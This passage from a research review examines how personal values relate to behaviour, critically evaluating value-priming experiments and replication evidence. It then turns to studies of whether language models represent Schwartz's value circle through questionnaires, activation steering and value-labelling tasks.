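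They tested this online with 1,724 people, mostly Americans, who first completed the questionnaire on 19 values. Each person then read three stories, each in one of three randomly assigned versions. One story was about hiring an immigrant for an IT job. In the first version, he had faced discrimination when looking for work. In the second, a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment. The third said only that he was an immigrant who suited the job. Another story was about sharing a ride with a stranger whom earlier passengers described as either very careful or short of sleep. The last was about taking a course whose teacher demanded either obedience or debate.

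The table shows how much more favourable people were to each act, on a seven-point scale, for every extra point of importance they gave the value.

| Act | Value | Act serves the value | Nothing said about the value | Act harms the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the immigrant | Universalism (concern for all) | +.46 | +.30 | −.32 |
| Sharing the ride | Personal security | +.22 | −.31 | −.28 |
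| Taking the course | Conformity to rules | +.16 | +.16 | −.08 |

In all three stories, changing the description reversed the direction of the link. The results for intentions were similar, except that people who valued security were no keener than others to ride with the careful driver (+.03, not significant). The middle column suggests that people brought their own beliefs to the stories. In that version of the ride story, the driver had mostly positive reviews and several negative ones, none of which mentioned safety. People who valued security were still less favourable to riding with him, though the negative reviews alone may have put them off.

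The effects were modest, with the combination of value and description accounting for about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in attitudes to hiring, 2 per cent for the ride and 1 per cent for the course. People's beliefs also didn't always match the results. Even when the teacher encouraged debate, people rated the course as fairly disciplined and organised (5.16 out of 7), so those who valued obeying rules should have liked it more than others did, but they liked it slightly less.

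A more basic problem is that the stories changed the facts as well as the interpretation. Hiring a man whom an employee has accused of harassment is a different act from hiring one who has faced discrimination, and anyone who cares about other people's welfare has reason to treat the two differently. Ponizovskiy and colleagues reply that people in real life also hear different facts about the same thing, for example when newspapers portray migrants either as victims or as a threat. That is true, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when two people know the same facts about an applicant and still disagree about whether hiring him is fair. It also measured only attitudes and intentions, and Ponizovskiy and colleagues call for a study of behaviour.

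Their account does help explain some of the weak correlations. Skimina and colleagues cite research by Lönnqvist and others on acts that express one value for some people and an opposing value for others. One donor may give to charity out of concern for the poor, and another because he wants his name on a building. As with attitudes to a disputed policy, these opposite links can cancel out across a group, even though each donor acts on his own values.

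### Can behaviour change values?

The man on the hiring panel might agree to mentor a young applicant because his manager needs a volunteer. A year later, he may conclude from the evenings he spent mentoring that equality must matter to him. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out their attitudes partly by observing what they do, much as an outsider would. Fischer extends this to values. People should infer values from their actions only when they feel they acted freely and the act wasn't too far out of character, so the man would infer less about his values if mentoring were part of his contract.

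Fischer proposes that in childhood, behaviour comes before values. An outgoing toddler notices that she enjoys other children, adults praise her for sharing her toys, and she gradually comes to value being with people. Once she has a settled idea of herself, her values can begin to guide larger choices, such as where to work. Fischer offers this as a theory that still needs to be tested by studies that follow children from infancy.

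Most of the direct evidence he gives comes from research on rituals. In an experiment by Mogan-Naidu, 40 people either did breathing exercises together or solved puzzles. Afterwards, those who had breathed together rated conservation values higher and self-direction and universalism lower. Fischer and Roepstorff questioned 137 people over 11 days at a religious festival in southeast Asia and found a gradual shift from self-centred values towards self-transcendence.

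These two results are hard to reconcile because universalism, a self-transcendence value, fell in the experiment. Perhaps rituals make people care more about their own group and less about outsiders, but a short questionnaire at a festival may not distinguish these two effects. The experiment is better evidence of cause because it compared two activities, though 40 people is a very small sample. At the festival, more devout people may have come on later days, and those who did change had also spent days among crowds of believers.

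Public statements also hint that values can follow behaviour. Suedfeld and Brcic found that branches of al-Qaeda referred less to universalism and self-direction as a major attack approached. Since such groups plan attacks long in advance, Fischer suggests that the decision to attack came before the change in values. But the statements were propaganda, and a group about to kill civilians has an obvious reason to stop talking about everyone's welfare, even if its members' values have not changed.

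### From correlation to cause

Values and behaviour would show the same correlation whether one influenced the other, each influenced the other, or both had a shared cause. For example, religious parents may teach their son to value tradition and also take him to services every week, and he may keep going as an adult because his friends are there. His values and behaviour would match, but changing his values might not stop him from going.

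Moods and life events can also affect both values and behaviour. Ye, Bardi and Ng (2025) followed students in mainland China, Hong Kong and Britain as they started university, and suggest in *Happiness may Shape What We Value* that well-being may influence values. A student who is happy in her first term might come to value novelty more and also join more clubs, without either change causing the other.

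Lake and colleagues measured values first and behaviour later, so the later behaviour could not have caused the earlier ratings. But someone who keeps religious holidays this year probably kept them two years ago too, and that earlier behaviour could have shaped their values. To address this, researchers would need to show that values predict changes in behaviour among people who started out behaving alike. Even then, some unmeasured difference between those people could explain the result.

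Random assignment removes such differences. Roccas and Sagiv describe a 30-minute exercise, developed by Arieli and colleagues, that made benevolence more important to people for at least four weeks. If people assigned to an exercise like this also helped others more over those weeks, the exercise must have caused the increase. Researchers would still have to show that it did so by changing the value rather than by simply encouraging people to help.

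## Does bringing a value to mind change behaviour?

An exercise that makes benevolence more important to people may also persuade them to help. Priming allows a cleaner comparison because researchers intend it to change only whether a person has a value in mind. The 2022 review *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* also makes Oyserman's point that values may affect behaviour only when something has activated them.

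Suppose a researcher asks the two members of the hiring panel to unscramble some sentences before the interviews. The woman's sentences contain the word "equality" and the man's contain "armchair". If having a value in mind is enough to guide behaviour, she should treat the candidates more equally than she otherwise would, even though she has learned nothing new about equality or the candidates.

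### Values that are part of the self

Verplanken and Holland (2002), in *Motivated decision-making*, reported six studies of when people act on their values. They focused especially on value centrality, how far a value is part of a person's idea of who they are. Both panel members might call protecting the environment very important, but she might feel she would be a different person if she stopped caring about it, while he approves of it without seeing it as part of who he is.

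When Verplanken and Holland primed environmental values, people paid more attention to environmental information, gave it more weight, and made more environmentally friendly choices, but only if those values were central to them. One task was to choose a television, according to *The Influence of Activating Environmental Values on Recycling Attitudes and Recycling Intentions* (Hendriks, 2020).

A small change in weight can reverse a choice like this. Suppose a buyer gives one television 8 for picture quality and 3 for saving energy, and gives another 6 and 8. If picture quality has a weight of 3 and saving energy a weight of 1, the buyer will narrowly prefer the first (27 to 26). If a prime raises the weight of saving energy to 2 without changing the buyer's scores, the buyer will prefer the second (34 to 30).

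In the other studies, people made choices in line with a value after they had acted against it in an unrelated setting, perhaps to make up for the lapse. When Verplanken and Holland made people focus on themselves, those whose altruistic values were central to their sense of self donated in line with those values. The centrality of a value also helped to predict how people voted, and the voting results showed that centrality differs from an attitude.

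Priming a value works best on people for whom it is already central, even though they presumably think of it often and one more reminder should add little. Verplanken and Holland argue that a value must be both activated and motivating to affect behaviour. Almost anyone can be reminded of the environment, but the reminder gives people a reason to act only if they want to be someone who protects it.

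There is some evidence that attention to the self affects how people organise values in memory. Verplanken, Trafimow and colleagues (2009), in *Different selves, different values*, found that people who focused on themselves while taking in a set of values spontaneously grouped individualistic values separately from values about relationships. This finding concerns how people process values, though, which doesn't necessarily affect how they behave.

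Researchers can assign primes at random but not how central a value is to a person's identity, so some other difference between people could explain why a prime works only for some of them. For example, people who build their identity around the environment may also know more about energy labels, and this knowledge could be what lets them use the reminder. Showing that a prime works in one half of a sample but not in the other also takes about four times as many people as showing that it works equally well in everyone.

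Later researchers have based practical advice on the finding. *Environmentally Sustainable Food Consumption*, a 2020 review, recommends priming environmental values in people who already hold them. Hendriks describes an experiment by Hahnel and colleagues in which people who had rated pictures of landscapes were willing to pay more for an electric car than people who had rated pictures of buildings.

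Hendriks adapted this task for recycling. He analysed answers from 108 people in the Netherlands, who rated ten landscapes either before or after answering questions about recycling. The order made no difference to their attitudes or intentions. But everyone had first read that the study was about the environment and recycling, so the control group had the topic in mind too. Attitudes also averaged 6.22 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the earlier findings.

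### Priming a value and measuring its opposite

Schwartz's circle implies that priming a value should also reduce behaviour that serves the opposite value. Maio and colleagues tested this in four experiments, published in the same paper as the one that used invented rankings to change students' values. All the participants were students at Cardiff University.

In Experiment 2, 116 students unscrambled 15 sentences containing stimulation values (such as "an exciting life"), tradition values (such as "humble" and "moderate") or the names of furniture. After two unrelated tasks, they compared themselves with the average student on 20 good traits and 20 bad ones. Most people think they are better than average, and Maio and colleagues expected tradition to make them more modest and stimulation to make them less so. (The paper's abstract says that this experiment primed security values, but the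 method section describes tradition values. Both belong to conservation.)

The 58 students in Experiment 3 unscrambled sentences containing security values, self-direction values or items of clothing. They then worked with a leaky pen and coloured in a dolphin with old, sticky crayons. Cleaning wipes were beside them. Scores ranged from 1, for students who never asked for a new pen or used the wipes, to 4, for those who did either during the first task.

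Experiment 4 primed the same two kinds of value in 60 students, this time with a memory task in which they learned and sorted values paired with positive adjectives. They then answered 48 quiz questions. Their curiosity score was the number of answers they wanted to know more about, divided by the number they hadn't known.

Experiment 5 used the memory task to prime achievement or benevolence in 112 students. They had five minutes to find up to 24 hidden words in a grid of letters. Later, the researcher said he had run out of money and asked if they would take part in more research without pay, for 10 minutes to two hours.

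The table shows the average for each group. The scores from Experiment 5 are in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Experiment and measure | Primed with values the behaviour serves | Control | Primed with opposing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Claiming to lack bad traits (100 = average student; lower is more modest) | Tradition: 109.56 | 116.62 | Stimulation: 121.39 |
| 3: Cleanliness | Security: 3.21 | 2.84 | Self-direction: 2.30 |
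| 4: Curiosity | Self-direction: 0.46 | 0.36 | Security: 0.24 |
| 5: Words found | Achievement: 0.71 | −0.17 | Benevolence: −0.54 |
| 5: Time volunteered | Benevolence: 0.85 | −0.13 | Achievement: −0.73 |

The results in every row are in the predicted order, but the evidence for the individual comparisons is much weaker. In Experiments 3 and 4, the two primed groups differed significantly from each other, but neither did from the control group. Priming the values that the behaviour served made little difference (p = .24 for cleanliness and .18 for curiosity), and priming the opposing values came closer to significance (p = .08 in both cases).

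Maio and colleagues point out that the effects of the opposing values would be significant in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Such a test is fair only if the researchers would have dismissed even a large difference in the other direction. The results therefore suggest that at least one of the primes had some effect, but they don't show which one.

Experiment 2 has a similar problem. The primes made no significant difference to how students rated themselves on good traits. For bad traits, Maio and colleagues report that both primed groups differed significantly from the control group. But the reported standard deviations are all below 3, which is far too small for a sum of 20 ratings, so they are presumably standard errors. If so, neither primed group differed significantly from the control group (t ≈ 1.7 for tradition and 1.2 for stimulation),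 though the primed groups still differed clearly from each other (t ≈ 3).

Some of the prime words also described the behaviour being measured. The security words included "clean", the self-direction words included "curiosity", and the benevolence words included "helpful". Someone who reaches for a wipe after reading "clean" may be responding to that word, without thinking about security. Responding to the word itself doesn't explain why achievement words would make students less willing to help, but only Experiment 5 of the four has solid evidence of such an effect (t(69) = 3.06).

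The effects in Experiment 5 are very large. In *Summary of published research*, a handout for charities, Sanderson and McQuilkin translate the scores into about an hour of volunteering after benevolence words, 40 minutes in the control group and 30 minutes after achievement words. The two primed groups were nearly two standard deviations apart, about as far as men and women are in average height. It's hard to believe that memorising a few words had so large an effect, especially as the students did the word search and answered questions about two imaginary situations before the request. The researcher also made the request himself, and Maio and colleagues don't say whether he knew which words each student had seen. If he did, he might have asked some of them more hopefully than others.

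Sanderson and McQuilkin's table contains other striking results from small groups. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, 83 per cent of people recycled their waste paper after reading about the environmental benefits of car-sharing, but only 15 per cent did so after reading about the money it saves. In the control group, 39 per cent recycled. Each group had only about 12 people, so one more or one fewer person recycling would change its percentage by about eight points.

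Another study in the table, by Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, contradicts the circle. Power is opposite the values that concern other people's welfare, yet 84 students who completed words such as "boss" and "authority" kept less money for themselves than a control group did. Sanderson and McQuilkin call this result anomalous. One could argue that power reminded the students of responsibility, but almost any failed prediction can be explained after the result is known.

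### Larger samples and hidden words

Preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their predictions and planned analyses before collecting data, makes this kind of rescue harder. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* reports two studies of several established priming methods, one in a large online sample and the other in a sample of the general population. Neither study found strong and consistent effects on people's values, or on their behaviour and intentions.

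People's values still correlated with their choices, so the studies could detect a relationship between the two. A value can be related to behaviour even if a brief reminder of it makes no difference. For example, a committed environmentalist may choose the efficient television with or without a prime, because she decided years ago to buy such things. The researchers also warn that the correlation doesn't show that values cause behaviour. Their results don't rule out a weak priming effect, or one limited to people for whom a particular value is central.

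Andersson, Miettinen and colleagues (2016), in *Subliminal Influence on Generosity*, looked for a limited effect of this kind. They measured the values of more than 300 people a week before the experiment. In the laboratory, each person made ten decisions about giving real money to charities. Before each decision, two words flashed on the screen for 17 milliseconds each, between rows of symbols that made them harder to see. The words related to universalism for some people and were neutral for others. People who don't notice a word can't respond to it by deliberately doing what the researcher seems to want.

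Universalism words didn't significantly increase donations overall. But among people who scored above the median on universalism, the words raised the average donation by 11 per cent, or 17 per cent after adjusting for other characteristics. Andersson and colleagues had predicted this. The result resembles the finding about central values, although people can rate a value highly without building their identity around it.

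Afterwards, Andersson and colleagues flashed the words again and paid people to type what they saw, and some could read them. The effect remained when the researchers adjusted for how many words each person recognised, but not when they excluded everyone who had recognised at least one. The prime may work only on people who can see it. However, people primed with universalism recognised more words than the others, so the exclusions removed different kinds of people from the two groups and left a smaller, less balanced sample. The experiment is promising evidence that the prime affects some people, but it doesn't establish that it does.

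A study that used a visible prime also had mixed results. In *Do We Recommend Lower Electricity Consumption after Priming* (Guath and Juslin, 2014), 351 people were in three groups. One group read that Americans are known for their generosity and family values, another read that they are known for wealth and competitiveness, and the third read nothing about what Americans are known for. Participants then recommended how much electricity the average American should use. The typical recommendation was worth $148 a month in the group that read about wealth and $139 in each of the other two groups. Attitudes to saving energy didn't differ significantly.

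Guath and Juslin based their experiment on one by Sheldon and colleagues. In that earlier experiment, the text about generosity lowered people's recommendations and the text about wealth made no difference. Both experiments found a gap between the two texts, but a different text caused it in each. Guath and Juslin suggest that reading about reasons to use less electricity, which everyone did, had already made their control group think about saving energy. They may be right, but the amount people recommend for others is also a poor guide to whether they turn off their own lights.

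### The dispute about priming

These conflicting results are part of a wider argument about social priming. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students who had unscrambled sentences containing words related to old age walked more slowly afterwards. Researchers later reported that words about money made people less helpful and that words about God made them more generous. Psychologists usually call these effects social priming to distinguish them from semantic priming, in which, for example, reading "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to recognise.

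*Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined 351 studies of how primes affect behaviour. The average effect was d = 0.37, about a third of a standard deviation. If this is accurate, a randomly chosen primed person has about a 60 per cent chance of showing more of the expected behaviour than a randomly chosen unprimed person. The estimate remained stable when Dai and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that journals publish mostly successful studies.

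Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked instead at close replications, which repeat an experiment as exactly as possible. They found 70 replications of 49 original findings. The original studies averaged 63 participants and an effect of 0.72. The replications averaged 434 participants, and their results depended heavily on who ran them.

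| Who ran the replication | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the independent teams ran from −0.03 to 0.03, so even a small average effect is unlikely. Preregistered replications also succeeded less often than others, in one of 27 cases compared with 11 of 43.

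Both averages can be correct, because one describes the studies that researchers reported and the other describes what happened when different people repeated some of them. Suppose a prime has no effect and researchers compare two groups of 30. By chance, about one experiment in 40 will produce a significant difference in the predicted direction. A difference has to be at least 0.52 to be significant, and these chance results will average about 0.6. If they made up three-fifths of the reported results and the rest averaged zero, the overall average would be about 0.37, even though no prime had worked.

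However, unpublished failures alone can't plausibly explain the whole average. To get that many positive results by chance, psychologists would have had to run more than 8,000 studies and leave nearly all of them unpublished. They would need far fewer studies if they measured several behaviours and reported only the one that showed an effect, or kept adding participants until the result was significant. Statistical corrections for unpublished studies may not catch these practices. Mac Giolla and colleagues point out that the corrections work better or worse depending on how common the practices are, which nobody knows.

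Another possibility is that some primes work and others don't, so the average of 0.37 could combine real effects with inflated or false ones. Independent teams tested only 35 findings, and may have chosen them because they looked doubtful. Dai and colleagues found that primes that name a behaviour had weaker effects when people valued the behaviour less, roughly as expected if primes work through people's goals. But someone who believes in these effects now needs to name a prime that works and have an independent team reproduce its effect.

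Defenders of priming also argue that the effects are delicate and depend on details of the setting that a replication may miss. This could explain one failure, but it's a poor explanation for 52 failures involving more than 160 researchers, unless somebody can say beforehand which details matter. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) says this defence took hold when psychologists published failures to reproduce Bargh's result as discoveries about when the effect occurs. By 2012 the results were so varied that a new experiment could plausibly have found anything from a slight reversal (−0.1) to a very large effect (+1.0). Large preregistered studies later failed to find the effect.

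The claim that primes work only on people with the right central values might be another condition of this sort. It's more credible than an exception noticed afterwards, because Verplanken and Holland had a theoretical reason for it and Andersson and colleagues predicted something similar. But it still needs a large independent test.

Maio and colleagues cited money priming in support of the circle of values, in which wealth and helpfulness belong to opposing groups. Dai and colleagues summarise an earlier review of 246 effects of money primes, which found an average effect size of 0.31. Published and unpublished studies both showed an effect, but preregistered ones didn't. The Association for Psychological Science's *Systematic Research Investigates Effects of Money on Thinking, Behavior* describes three further experiments from 2017, with inconsistent results.

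The value-priming experiments share many features with studies that have proved unreliable elsewhere. Maio and colleagues repeated their basic result, but only in their own laboratory and with a new measure each time. The experiments on typical and atypical cases of equality have the same weakness.

Even if the average effect of 0.37 were accurate, an experiment would need about 115 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation* makes the same point about an earlier average of 0.33, and adds that because this figure is so small, previous studies probably overestimated the effect. In Experiments 3 and 4, with about 20 students per group, a prime of average strength would have produced a significant difference from the control group only about one time in five. Comparing two opposing primes raises the chance to about three in five,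 because their effects add up. The lack of significant differences from the control groups therefore doesn't prove that the primes had no effect, but the experiments were too small to support firm conclusions either way.

### From memory to conduct

The evidence that primes bring related ideas to mind is much better. Dai and colleagues cite a review of 88 effects in which words shown too briefly to notice influenced how people processed related words, with an average effect size of 0.80. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated an experiment on thoughts of death with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories. The prime again made such thoughts more accessible, and the effect was larger when they were measured without a delay. Death isn't a value, but there's no obvious reason why a value such as equality should be harder to bring to mind.

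Students in Experiment 5 were much more helpful even after several other tasks, which is odd if the effect of a prime fades with time. Some researchers argue that an activated goal, unlike an activated word, persists until the person has had a chance to satisfy it. That would explain the result, but only if the words gave the students a goal, which is disputed.

Attention comes between memory and behaviour. Verplanken and Holland found that people with central environmental values noticed and used relevant information more after a prime. This effect is easier to believe than the word "helpful" leading someone to do an hour of unpaid work, because it is a smaller step, but the evidence for it is far weaker than a 22-laboratory replication. The effect also depends on relevant information being available. For example, a buyer choosing between two televisions can't give more weight to energy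 use if neither has an energy label.

A prime's effect may weaken at each step between bringing a value to mind and acting on it. Suppose a prime correlates .5 with how readily someone thinks of equality, which correlates .5 with seeing a decision as a matter of equality, which correlates .5 with treating people equally. If the prime affects behaviour only through these steps, its correlation with behaviour will be .5 × .5 × .5, or about .13. An experiment would need about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. A prime could therefore have a clear effect on a memory test even if its effect on behaviour is hard to detect.

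We can also learn little about deliberate thought from the failed replications. If the chair of the hiring panel asks members to explain how each decision treats the candidates equally, they have to decide what equality requires, and they know that others will hear their answer. Unscrambling a sentence containing "equality" involves neither. Experiments in which people list their reasons for a value fall somewhere between these two tasks, and we can't assume their effects will fail to replicate just because the effects of single words did.

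A better test of value priming would first measure how central the value is to each person. At least a week later, it would randomly assign people to read value words or neutral ones, then give them a choice with real stakes. If the prime had an effect of 0.37 on the half of the sample for whom the value was most central, and none on the rest, researchers would need about 920 people to have a good chance of detecting this difference.

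## Can a language model represent what human values mean?

Saying that a machine represents a value could mean three things. The machine might carry information about the value, for instance that equality has more to do with social justice than with wealth. It might apply the value correctly to a new case, such as a shortlist it has never processed. Or the value might guide its choices, as equality guides those of a committed egalitarian. An atheist who understands devoutness may represent it in the first two senses, but it doesn't guide his choices.

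Questions and measurements can test whether language models contain information about values and apply it. Finding out whether values also motivate the models requires separate evidence about how they behave.

### Do models relate values as people do?

An early study, *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), used a dictionary to find value words in ChatGPT's text and tested whether words for compatible values tended to appear together. It also compared the counts with how often those words occur in English generally, since a model could mention one value more than another just because the words for that value are more common.

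In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57 portraits for Schwartz's 19 values to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times under each of five sets of instructions. The researchers mapped the correlations between values and laid each map over one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. They added up the squared distances between matching points, so zero would be a perfect match.

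| Instructions | Misfit with the human map, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| The questionnaire alone | .42 to .92 |
| Answer as a person with a given name | .12 to .71 |
| Answer as a person of a given age, gender, job and hobby | .15 to .75 |
| Answer as a character the model has just invented | .22 to .58 |
| Answer as a person who holds a given value | .10 to .23 |

The fit in the first row is poor partly because correlations between values depend on differences between respondents, and 300 runs of one model do not differ in the way 300 people do. Given only the questionnaire, the models either gave almost the same answers every time or answered inconsistently about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that they cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities.

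Naming a value in the instructions supplies the missing differences. When the instructions described someone who obeys all rules and laws, a model also gave high scores to neighbouring values and low scores to those on the other side of the circle. The instructions didn't mention these other values, so the model must have had information about how they relate to obedience. However, the circle is easier to find in a sample of imaginary people each built around one value than in a real population, because the sample contains hardly anyone who loves both rules and adventure.

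Values can also form a circle when researchers don't start from Schwartz's list. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) describes five dimensions of value in models' output. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality were positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with risk-taking. The five dimensions fitted a circle, but five points fit a circle much more easily than Schwartz's 19.

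### Sorting 140 statements

In a Q-sort, each person places a set of statements in columns that run from least to most important. Each column has a fixed number of spaces, so people have to prioritise. Researchers then correlate people rather than statements to find groups who sorted the set in similar ways.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with eight spaces in each end column and 28 in the middle one. They found three shared viewpoints, which they called empathic protection (22 people), civic decency (8), and liberty and accountability (5). Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families then ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings. The newest included GPT-5.2 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which later models have overtaken.

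Zheng and colleagues positioned the statements once using the human sorts and once using each model's sorts, then compared the distances between statements. The highest correlation was only .18, for DeepSeek-V3, and many were close to zero. Newer models did not do consistently better.

These figures are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the human positions come from differences between people, while a model's positions come from differences between its repeated runs. Two Qwen3 models produced the same ranking every time, so they had no usable positions. In the other models, the variation between runs may be mostly noise, and there is no reason to expect noise to follow the structure of human disagreement.

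Comparing average rankings avoids this problem, but the correlations were still weak. A model's average ranking typically correlated .14 with the human viewpoint it most resembled, and never above .33. The rankings also depended heavily on the wording of the request. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the request for GPT-5.1, the new average ranking correlated only .10 with the old one at one setting and .30 at the other, though they ran each wording just three times.

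The task may explain some of this. People could move statements between columns on a screen, whereas a model had to write out the labels of all 140 statements in order. Most people would do badly if they had to dictate such a list from start to finish, even if they understood every statement. The models' failure to produce a stable, humanlike ranking in this format therefore doesn't show that they misunderstand how the values relate.

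### Is the circle more than word statistics?

Pellert and colleagues found that the wording of Schwartz's questionnaire produces a rough circle without any respondents. A circle in a model's answers could therefore come entirely from the meanings of the questions. Pellert and colleagues attribute their result to statistical regularities in language, but in a broad sense nearly everything a language model has learned comes from such regularities. It is more useful to ask whether a model's representation of a value is tied to particular words, and whether it affects the model's answers.

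To find out, researchers look at activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected answers to real users' questions, mainly from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which answers expressed a given value. For each value, Han and colleagues then calculated

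v = (average activations when an answer expresses the value) − (average activations when it doesn't)

Suppose each list had only two numbers, which averaged 0.9 and 0.2 for answers that express security and 0.3 and 0.1 for the rest. The direction for security would be the difference, (0.6, 0.1). In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each list has 3,584 numbers.

They did this once for ordinary answers and once for answers the model gave when instructed to prioritise the value, then took the direction common to both results. When they reduced the ten common directions to two dimensions, the values fell into Schwartz's four higher-order groups. These groups matched his circle fairly well (R² of about .6 to .7). The order of the ten values matched it less closely, though still better than chance.

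Some evidence suggests that these directions capture more than English words. Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it answers. Steering with directions from English text raised scores for the intended value by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point English questionnaire, 1.37 on the Chinese one and 1.29 on the Korean one. Han and colleagues also examined individual neurons, the units that contribute to the activations. According to an automated method for describing neurons, some of those linked to achievement responded to text about personal projects and overcoming setbacks, even when it never mentioned achievement.

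The transfer between languages is less conclusive than it seems, because directions from answers that followed explicit instructions tended to make stock words for the value more likely, including their translations. A direction that raised the probability of "success" in several languages would also transfer between them, even if it captured little of what achievement means. The neurons that responded to setbacks are harder to explain this way, but the automated descriptions of them may be wrong.

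Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the circle in more models and with several ways of finding a direction. Their roughly 26,000 questions covered Schwartz's 19 values plus objectivity, and each had one answer that expressed a value and one neutral answer. If 20 values are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are 18° apart, so the expected similarity between two directions is cos(18° × number of steps), which is .95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites.

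| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training to follow instructions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed activations | .22 | .13 |
| Best method of finding directions | .51 | .33 |

The figures are rank correlations between the similarities in the model and those the circle predicts. Larger models in the same family generally did better, but general ability predicted scores poorly across families. Gemma-4-31B, one of the strongest open models in the study, scored .38, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored .41. Training to follow instructions seems to make the circle less distinct, though Abootorabi and colleagues don't show which part of that training is responsible.

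Their comparison of methods is more informative than the size of any one correlation. Some methods find a value's direction by averaging over many examples, as Han and colleagues did. Others search for whatever direction makes the model choose the answer that expresses the value. Both types changed the model's answers about equally well, but directions from the search methods showed no reliable sign of the circle, with correlations of .03 to .12 in the same model. So a direction can push a model towards answers that favour equality without having any sensible relation to the model's directions for other values.

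The averaged directions also had the side effects that Schwartz's theory predicts. Steering towards one value made the model more likely to choose answers expressing compatible values and less likely to choose answers expressing opposing ones. This suggests that the circle is part of how the model produces its answers, not just a pattern that researchers can find in its activations.

Some of the circle could come from shared examples. A single argument often expresses several values, which may give neighbouring values similar directions. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with only one label, the correlations fell, but the averaging methods still did better than the search methods. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a study of labelling values in text, compares Schwartz's order with a randomly shuffled circle and with distances based on how often two labels occur together.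 Applying the same controls to activations would show whether Schwartz's circle describes them better than co-occurrence does.

These studies support the claim that models carry information about how values relate, and that the information is not tied to one set of words. That it probably comes from human writing is no objection to calling it information, since people also learn about values from books. But a model can contain an accurate map of human conflicts without having any of those conflicts itself. (Researchers need access to a model's activations for this work, so it covers open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 and not the strongest commercial ones.)

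### Recognising a value in a text

Before a model can apply a value to a situation, it has to recognise that the value is involved. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. One text says that people have to study and acquire knowledge by themselves, which expresses self-direction. For each text, each model listed the three values that fitted best, in order.

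In the 20 models that reliably gave usable answers, the first choice was correct 68.3 per cent of the time, and the right value was among the three choices 89.2 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, got 85.9 per cent right on its first choice. When models chose the wrong value, they still tended to land in the right part of the circle. Neighbours of the right value made up 50.9 per cent of the errors, compared with 24.4 per cent if the same wrong answers had been shuffled at random among the texts.

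People also find this task difficult. Two people labelled each text independently, and they chose the same value for only 62.4 per cent of the texts. Individual judgments matched the official label 78.1 per cent of the time, less often than the best models did. But the official labels came from two language models. Chetvergov and colleagues started with 70,649 texts, kept only those on which both models agreed, and chose the highest-scoring ones for each value. This selects texts that are easy for language models, and a model's high accuracy partly reflects its agreement with other models.

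For the 611 texts where both human annotators had independently chosen the official label, the models' first choices were correct 70.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than for the full set. The results therefore don't depend on labels that only a machine would choose. The models were also at a disadvantage, because they saw only the names of the ten values, while the annotators had definitions and examples.

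Many of the errors ran in one direction. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. Their accuracy was lower for universalism than for any other value, at 47.5 per cent. In the cases that Chetvergov and colleagues examined, the models typically reduced concern for everyone to care between individuals. A system that does this might treat a demand that all applicants have an equal chance as a request to be kind to one of them. The models also labelled 13.7 per cent of the tradition texts (keeping customs) as conformity (obeying), but only 2.3 per cent of the conformity texts as tradition.

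Such errors matter more in aggregate. Although many confused neighbouring values, more than half crossed a boundary between higher-order groups. A profile of the whole collection based on the models' labels would overstate openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understate conservation by 3.0.

Models do much worse on sentences that nobody has selected for clarity. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested them on sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Each sentence could express any number of the 19 values, and about half expressed none. Performance was measured with F1, which combines the share of a system's labels that are correct with the share of true labels it finds. The scores were averaged over the 19 values, and a perfect score is 1. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral Large, working from instructions alone, never scored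 above .241. A far smaller model trained on labelled sentences from the same collection reached .314.

This is difficult partly because a sentence often doesn't state the value it expresses. In one article, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to keep up its standard of living. Human annotators labelled the sentence as societal security, but the small trained model, given only that sentence, labelled it as caring for others. The model got it right when it was also given the full article and some notes about societal security. But the same kind of notes led it to wrongly add societal security to another sentence in the article.

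The three larger models, by contrast, generally did worse with the full article than with the sentence alone. Short notes on the meaning of values helped them in every condition. Yeste and Rosso also tested Gemma with randomly chosen notes, which gave little or no benefit. The instructions already defined all 19 values, so the notes helped by pointing out the distinction that was relevant to the sentence. Typical cases of equality may have helped people in Maio's experiments in a similar way. However, the models in this study are no longer new, and Yeste and Rosso didn't show them any worked examples, which could have raised their scores.

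### Whose examples has a model learned?

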